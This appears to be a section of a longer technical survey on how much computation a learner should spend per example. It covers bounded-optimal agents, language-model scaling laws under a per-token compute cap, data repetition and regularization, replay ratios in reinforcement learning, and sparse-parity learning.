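Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, asked how to define the best program among those that decide how to use their own time. Classical decision theory defines a rational agent as one that always takes the best action given what it has observed. No real program can do this on a complicated task, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searched until it found the best move would run out of time first. Russell and Subramanian therefore define the best program instead of the best action, and call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine has a higher expected score in the same environment.

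Their example is a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. It can choose from several procedures, and the slower ones are more accurate. If the time until the next letter is known, the best program runs the most accurate procedure that can finish in time. If each second of computation carries a fixed penalty, the best program runs the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting its total penalty, which is the earlier stopping rule.

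If the next letter may come at any moment, running several procedures in sequence can be better than running any single one. Suppose the letter is equally likely to arrive at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, and a procedure that runs for t seconds has quality 1 − e^(−t/2). The best single procedure takes 3 seconds and has an expected quality of 0.54. Running a 2-second procedure and then a 4-second one gives 0.60, because the program has an answer ready earlier and often a better one later. In Russell and Subramanian's simulation, which used 40 networks and random arrivals, the best sequence beat the best single network by about 7% without extra hardware when letters arrived every ten seconds on average.

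### Why a faster machine can make up for a worse program

Which program is best depends on small details of the machine and the arrival times, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some constant k, its worst-case score on a machine k times faster is at least as high as any other program's on the original machine, in every sufficiently complex environment. Complexity theory similarly ignores constant factors in running time. Here the constant has to apply to the machine's speed, because the next letter arrives whether or not the program has finished.

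Under this standard, one program can suit every kind of deadline. The designer finds the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and runs them one after another. In t seconds, a machine four times faster does 4t seconds of the original machine's work. By the factor-of-four argument, the sequence has then completed a program at least as good as the best one for a deadline of t.

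In their example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. For a deadline between 0 and 10 seconds, one of the best sequences runs the first procedure and then the second, reaching quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7. The combined program on the faster machine reaches 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and 0.7 after 2.75. The program still needs a signal at the deadline or a target quality at which to stop.

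But a constant factor may matter a great deal to a learner with a fixed budget. The least-squares mail filter that skips three messages out of four could process every message on a machine four times faster. Asymptotic bounded optimality treats this difference as unimportant.

### The cost of finding the best program

The best program may be extremely hard to find. Russell and Subramanian note that a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and they do not claim to know the best one for chess. They do have a fast method for finding the best sequence of given procedures when the deadline follows a simple distribution, such as a uniform or exponential one. John Binder showed that finding the best sequence can take exponentially many look-ups when the distribution is arbitrary and the designer can only look it up one point at a time.

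The designer may also have to learn the procedures and their qualities from examples. Russell and Subramanian prove that if each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within ε′ of the truth, then the resulting program falls short of the best sequence by at most ε + 2ε′. For some kinds of procedure, the number of examples needed grows polynomially with the size of the procedures and with 1/ε and 1/ε′.

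Another objection is that deciding what to compute also takes computation. In the stopping example, a program that uses τ = 1 when the true value is 2 loses 0.025, as much as it would lose from a quarter-second delay. Correcting the estimate is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than a quarter of a second. In general, choosing the best computation can be harder than the original problem. Bounded optimality avoids this regress because the designer does the optimising once, before the program runs.

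That works only while the best program stays the same. Russell and Subramanian note that an agent too small for its environment, like the filter that cannot recognise a spam campaign, may have to keep rewriting itself. It then has to optimise itself while it runs, using the same machine and computing budget it needs to process messages.

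## What do experiments on neural networks show about computation per example?

For most neural networks, no theory predicts how far the error will fall with a given amount of data and computation, so researchers train many small networks, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict larger runs. They have done this most thoroughly for language models, which learn to predict the next token (word piece) of a text. Each token of training text is an example, and computation per example here means computation per token.

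### A cap on operations per token

A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to process one token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working out the correction takes about twice as many again, so one pass costs about 6N operations per token. If a learner can spend at most c operations on each token it receives and makes r passes, then 6Nr cannot exceed c, and the model can have at most

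N = c/(6r)

parameters. The usual formula for the model's loss on new text, after training on D tokens, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the part that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the price of a small model, and the third is the price of limited training data. Under the cap, N stays fixed while D grows, so the third term shrinks to nothing and the loss approaches

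E + A · (6r/c)^α.

More data cannot bring the loss below this floor. Only a larger c, fewer passes or a better kind of model can.

The most recent coefficients come from Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, who trained a grid of models with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters on up to 316 billion tokens and found E = 1.75, A = 500, α = 0.34, B = 710 and β = 0.31. If computation is capped at 6 billion operations per token, the model can have a billion parameters with one pass over the data, or 250 million with four passes.

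| Tokens received | One pass, 1 billion parameters | Four passes, 250 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.34 | 3.20 |
| 10 billion | 2.75 | 2.81 |
| 100 billion | 2.46 | 2.63 |
| 1 trillion | 2.32 | 2.54 |
| Unlimited | 2.19 | 2.45 |

The last column overstates the value of repeated tokens by counting each one as equal to a new token. Even so, four passes are worth the extra computation only below about 4 billion tokens. Above that, the learner does better to use all its allowed computation on a larger model. With α = 0.34, halving the part of the loss that comes from model size takes 7.7 times as many operations per token.

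The formula dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to more than 400 models in the study known as Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their values as A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the exponents have hardly changed since. Their rule of thumb was to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. If N is D/20, the computation per token, 6N, is 0.3D, so it has to grow in proportion to the dataset. A run on 20 billion tokens uses 6 billion operations per token, and a run on 10 trillion uses 3 trillion. The learner in the table can follow the rule up to 20 billion tokens, and beyond that it falls increasingly short of the computation the rule requires.

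Companies often accept this kind of floor on purpose because smaller models cost less to run. Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Under the 2022 coefficients, its limited size adds about 0.17 to the loss, while its limited data adds only 0.08.

The exact height of the floor is less certain than it looks in the table. Videau and colleagues show that the formula is inaccurate when a model is very small or very large for its data, because it treats model size and data as independent. To correct this, they raise the sum of the last two terms to a power k, which they estimate at 0.31 on their grid. The new formula's average error on the largest held-out runs was 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the old one. It predicts a floor of about 2.26 for a billion parameters, instead of 2.19. None of their runs was long enough for the loss to level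 off, so both floors are extrapolations.

The existence of a floor is easier to defend. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) splits the loss into parts for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely to do well on new data. With unlimited data and training, only the part for model size remains. The paper's formula predicted held-out runs most accurately in 16 of 18 tests, which covered images and physical simulations as well as text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) replaces N in the formula with computation per token, which makes the link to a cap explicit.

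### What a repeated token is worth

When text is scarce, a learner can spend spare computation on further passes. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues modelled this by counting U different tokens, after R extra passes, as

U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

new ones, where R* is a fitted constant. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) sums up their main result as up to four passes being close to lossless. By this formula a further pass may be useless but never does harm. Later experiments contradict that, and Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, point out that the 2023 fit left out most of the runs in which the loss had gone back up.

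Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the harm directly. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes, and compared each run with a run of the same length on new text. A token seen for the second time was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte of text, was close to

0.02 · z^1.07,

where z is the number of extra passes divided by the number of different tokens per parameter. For four passes over a billion tokens, that is 0.004 for a model of 75 million parameters and 0.018 for one of 300 million. Larger models therefore tolerate fewer passes over the same text. On a billion tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model of 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one of 2 billion.

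This limits how much computation per token is useful. With half a billion tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data, or 5.2 billion operations per token. With a billion tokens, they predict it with 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes, or about 10 billion operations per token. Within the range they tested, computation beyond these amounts raised the predicted loss, however they divided it between model size and passes.

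Their smallest budget was five training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues tested a smaller one in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). They added a penalty for overfitting to the 2022 formula, then trained the model that each formula recommended for a dataset of half a billion tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. All three runs therefore used about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token in the dataset.

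| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 formula | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2023 formula | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

With half the computation, the 2022 formula called for 390 million parameters and 8 passes, and the resulting model had a perplexity of 18.95. Doubling the computation per token while following this formula therefore made the model worse. With the formula of Lovelace and colleagues, the same doubling lowered perplexity from 18.48 to 17.73.

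The order of the repeats also matters, especially for a learner on a stream. Chai and Xiong compared runs that went through the whole text several times with runs that repeated each portion several times in a row. Repeating in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, while shuffling the portions within each pass changed it by less than 0.01. A stream learner with time to spare should therefore store old text and come back to it later. In the theory of hidden directions, taking two steps in a row on each example gave a large gain, but that theory covers only two steps and a far simpler task.

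The number of useful passes also depends on the kind of text. Computer code is more repetitive than prose, and a model's loss starts to rise after fewer passes over it. After 16 passes over 200 million tokens, a small model trained on code had a loss 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest, while one trained on books was still at its lowest loss.

Chai and Xiong found that a repeated token is worth more when there are more training tokens per parameter, but Qin and colleagues found the reverse. Chai and Xiong took the value from measured runs, while Qin and colleagues calculated it from a fitted formula, where a small error in the loss can greatly change the answer. Qin and colleagues also tuned weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and Chai and Xiong did not use it.

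### Regularization raises the limit

Weight decay is a form of regularization, which discourages a model from memorising its training data. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million training tokens and no limit on computation. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay for each model size. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this tuning, the loss kept falling as the models grew, towards a predicted limit of 3.43.

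Training several separate models and averaging their predictions did better still. Three models of 300 million parameters, each trained for 16 passes, together use about 9 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Their average had a lower loss than the 3.43 that Kim and colleagues predicted for a single model of unlimited size. Kim and colleagues' best method, which increased both the size and the number of models, reached a predicted loss that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match. A learner with spare computation but little text may therefore gain more from extra models than from extra passes. Training one model to imitate many can then reduce the computation needed to make predictions. A single model of 300 million parameters trained to imitate eight kept 83% of the gain.

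Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tried another use for the computation. At each step, their models predict the next token twice, once from the ordinary text and once from a copy with some tokens hidden at random, which adds a second calculation. Added to strong weight decay, the second prediction helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. It lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens from 3.347 to 3.317. Tuning the weight decay and other settings had a much larger effect, lowering the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42 on the same amount of text.

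### A billion tokens, with GPUs and time counted separately

Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, varied the batch size, which the earlier studies had mostly held fixed. She trained models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens of web text. For each model and batch size, she tuned the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of passes, and measured the loss on 100 million tokens of other text.

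For all three models, the best batch size was about 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Public training recipes for models of similar size use 512 to 2,048 sequences. Reducing the batch from 512 to 64 lowered the largest model's loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised its best number of passes from 8 to 20. Min attributes this to the noisier corrections from small batches, which make memorising harder. Below 64, the loss rose again because the model took so many steps that it overfitted anyway. Weight decay mattered most with large batches. At a batch size of 64, the value that was best for one pass stayed best as the number of passes increased.

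Min also cut the documents into new sequences before every pass, used one table of weights for both reading and predicting tokens, and applied weight decay to that table. These changes lowered the largest model's loss to 2.946 and raised its best number of passes to 32. The smallest model's best number of passes rose from 112 to 240. Chai and Xiong, who used no weight decay, had found the lowest loss after about 15 passes for a model of nearly that size trained on the same number of tokens. The two studies used different text and optimizers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that regularization can raise the useful computation per token more than tenfold.

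GPUs can process the sequences in a batch in parallel, but each training step has to wait for the one before it. Training on the same tokens in smaller batches therefore needs fewer GPUs but takes longer, so Min set separate limits on GPUs and time. With a time limit equivalent to 8,000 steps, the largest model reached its best loss with a large batch on 64 GPUs. With four times as long, a small batch on 16 GPUs beat the large batch, even though it used fewer GPUs for the same time. So using a bigger batch to fill every available GPU can make the model worse.

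The GPUs could also split up the work within each step, which shortens training without changing the batch but uses the extra GPUs inefficiently. In Min's simulation, eight times as many GPUs trained the largest model only 2.7 times faster.

She then extrapolated to a model of 70 billion parameters and a pool of 10 trillion tokens. Her fitted curves gave 214 passes over the pool with a batch of 1,536 sequences, or 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds per step, training would take 22.6 years on 6,144 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Each token would get about 9 × 10¹³ operations, compared with 4 × 10¹¹ in a single pass. Large companies have more than 6,144 GPUs, so the obstacle would be training time.

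Min calls these figures illustrative, and they should be read only that way. Her largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and her largest pool had 3 billion tokens, while the prediction is for a model more than 40 times larger and a pool more than 3,000 times larger. The target was also demanding, since the run had to come within 0.001 of the lowest loss on the fitted curve, and a far shorter run might reach nearly the same loss.

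### Insurance data

The same pattern appears outside language. In the insurance study, ten times as much computation closed about 12.5% of the remaining gap to the lowest achievable error with the full dataset, but only about 1.5% with 5% of the data.

*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* found small gains from much more computation per example. Its data had about 4 million rows, one for each insurance policy and period. The simplest model used roughly 750 operations per row in each pass, and the largest network used about 6 billion. Eight million times as much computation lowered the error measure from 0.29200 to 0.28885, or 1.1%. When data were scarce, averaging five separately trained networks often helped more than enlarging the network, much as Kim and colleagues found for text. The results come from one motor insurance portfolio, and the computation counts leave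 out how many passes each model needed.

### Updates per step in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning a program collects its own examples. At each step it sees the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and it stores this record in memory. In value-based methods, a network estimates the total future reward of each action. An update takes a batch of stored records and moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. The number of updates per new step is called the replay ratio, or updates-to-data ratio. With N parameters, a batch of B records and a replay ratio of σ, *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* puts the computation at about

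10 · N · B · σ

operations per step. For a network of a million parameters and batches of 256, that is 2.6 billion operations at a ratio of 1.

Raising the replay ratio should help a program learn more from each step, which is valuable when the steps come from a physical robot, but for years it tended to make programs worse. In 2022 Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues showed that early experience can badly mislead a network. They made 100,000 updates on a simulated walking robot's first 100 steps, then continued training as usual, and the program never recovered. They also found that a fresh network learned well from the records of a program that had failed at a high replay ratio, so the collected experience was not the problem.

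A network can get stuck in this way for two reasons. It may fit the stored records closely and still be wrong about the situations that its new behaviour leads to. Its targets also keep changing, because each one includes the network's own estimate. After many updates on changing targets, a network can lose its ability to learn new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues proposed resetting part or all of the network to random weights from time to time while keeping the stored records. Performance drops after each reset, but the network relearns quickly from those records. Later that year Pierluca D'Oro and colleagues tied the resets to the number of updates and reached ratios of up to 128 on simulated robots. Regularization also made high ratios possible. In 2021 Xinyue Chen and colleagues had trained ten networks together and used the lower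 of the estimates from two networks chosen at random, which prevented overly optimistic estimates and allowed 20 updates per step. Other groups got similar ratios with fewer networks by adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and by keeping the signals inside the network at a standard scale.

With these failures under control, it became possible to measure what extra updates achieve. The 2025 study tested three algorithms on three sets of simulated control tasks. It found that the number of steps needed to reach a given score is close to

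D_min + (b/σ)^a,

where D_min, a and b are constants fitted to the task. As σ grows, the second term vanishes and the program still needs D_min steps, so there is a minimum of experience that no amount of computation can replace. Language models under a cap have the opposite limit, a loss that no amount of data can remove. The fit held only when the batch size and the learning rate both came down as σ went up, since large values of either make overfitting and loss of plasticity worse.

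Total computation is the number of steps times the operations per step. Once D_min accounts for most of the steps, more updates per step save little experience, and computation grows almost in proportion to Bσ. On some tasks, lowering the ratio below a certain point saved no more computation because the program needed so many more steps.

That study kept the network size fixed. A larger network also raises the computation per step, and in 2024 Michal Nauman and colleagues found that enlarging a well-regularized network improved learning more than extra updates did. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) varied network size and replay ratio together. In small networks, larger batches quickly made the value estimates less accurate, but large networks could use large batches without this problem. The best replay ratio therefore depends on the network, and a result for a small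 network may not hold for a larger one.

### Finding three inputs among a hundred

In these experiments nobody knows how much computation the task requires. Theorists do know this for sparse parity, at least for methods that learn from averages over the data, as gradient descent does. Each input is a list of n numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. With n = 100 and k = 3, there are 161,700 possible sets of three. About 20 correctly labelled examples are usually enough to single out the right set, but the learner still has to search for it.

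In 2022 Boaz Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network on this task with SGD. The networks learned it in a number of steps that grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent that rose with k. For most of that time the error stayed at the level of guessing, and then it fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues showed that the network makes gradual progress during this time rather than searching at random for the right inputs. The updates to the weights on the k relevant inputs differ slightly, on average, from the updates to the other weights, and this difference builds up over many steps long before the error falls. A scheduler like LaiRA, which drops tasks whose loss curve looks unpromising, would therefore drop this task while the network was still making progress.

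In 2023 Benjamin Edelman and colleagues described how a larger network, more examples, more training steps or more luck can each help a learner with this search, and how more of one can make up for less of another. They showed that a wide network needs fewer examples if each neuron starts out connected to only a few random inputs.

The arithmetic is simple if constants and logarithms are left out. A neuron connected to s of the n inputs has all k relevant ones among them with probability of about (s/n)^k, so a network needs about (n/s)^k neurons to contain one such lucky neuron. That neuron only has to tell the relevant inputs from s − k others, which takes about s^(k−1) examples. For n = 100 and k = 3:

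| Inputs per neuron | Neurons | Examples | Operations per example | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 10⁶ |
| 50 | 8 | 2,500 | 400 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10⁶ |

With 100 times as much computation per example, the network needs 100 times fewer examples, so the total computation stays at n^k. A wide network can test many guesses on the same examples, while a narrow one needs new examples to refine a single guess. This example illustrates the tradeoff, but real networks need many more neurons than it assumes.

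In 2024 Yiwen Kou and colleagues proved that the first row is attainable. Their fully connected network, whose width does not depend on n, learns the task from about n^(k−1) examples using a version of SGD that keeps only the sign of each correction. It uses n operations per example, so the total is again n^k, which matches the lower bound for methods that learn from averages. For such methods, changing the width can trade the number of examples against computation per example but cannot reduce the total computation much.

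Ordinary training can be far from this frontier. On the parity task of Liu and colleagues, training on all possible inputs took far more computation than training on a small share of them.

Edelman and colleagues also tested wide, sparsely connected networks on real data tables, where a few columns often determine the answer. These networks needed fewer examples than ordinary ones, and on some tables they outperformed carefully tuned random forests, which average many decision trees and are usually hard to beat when examples are few.
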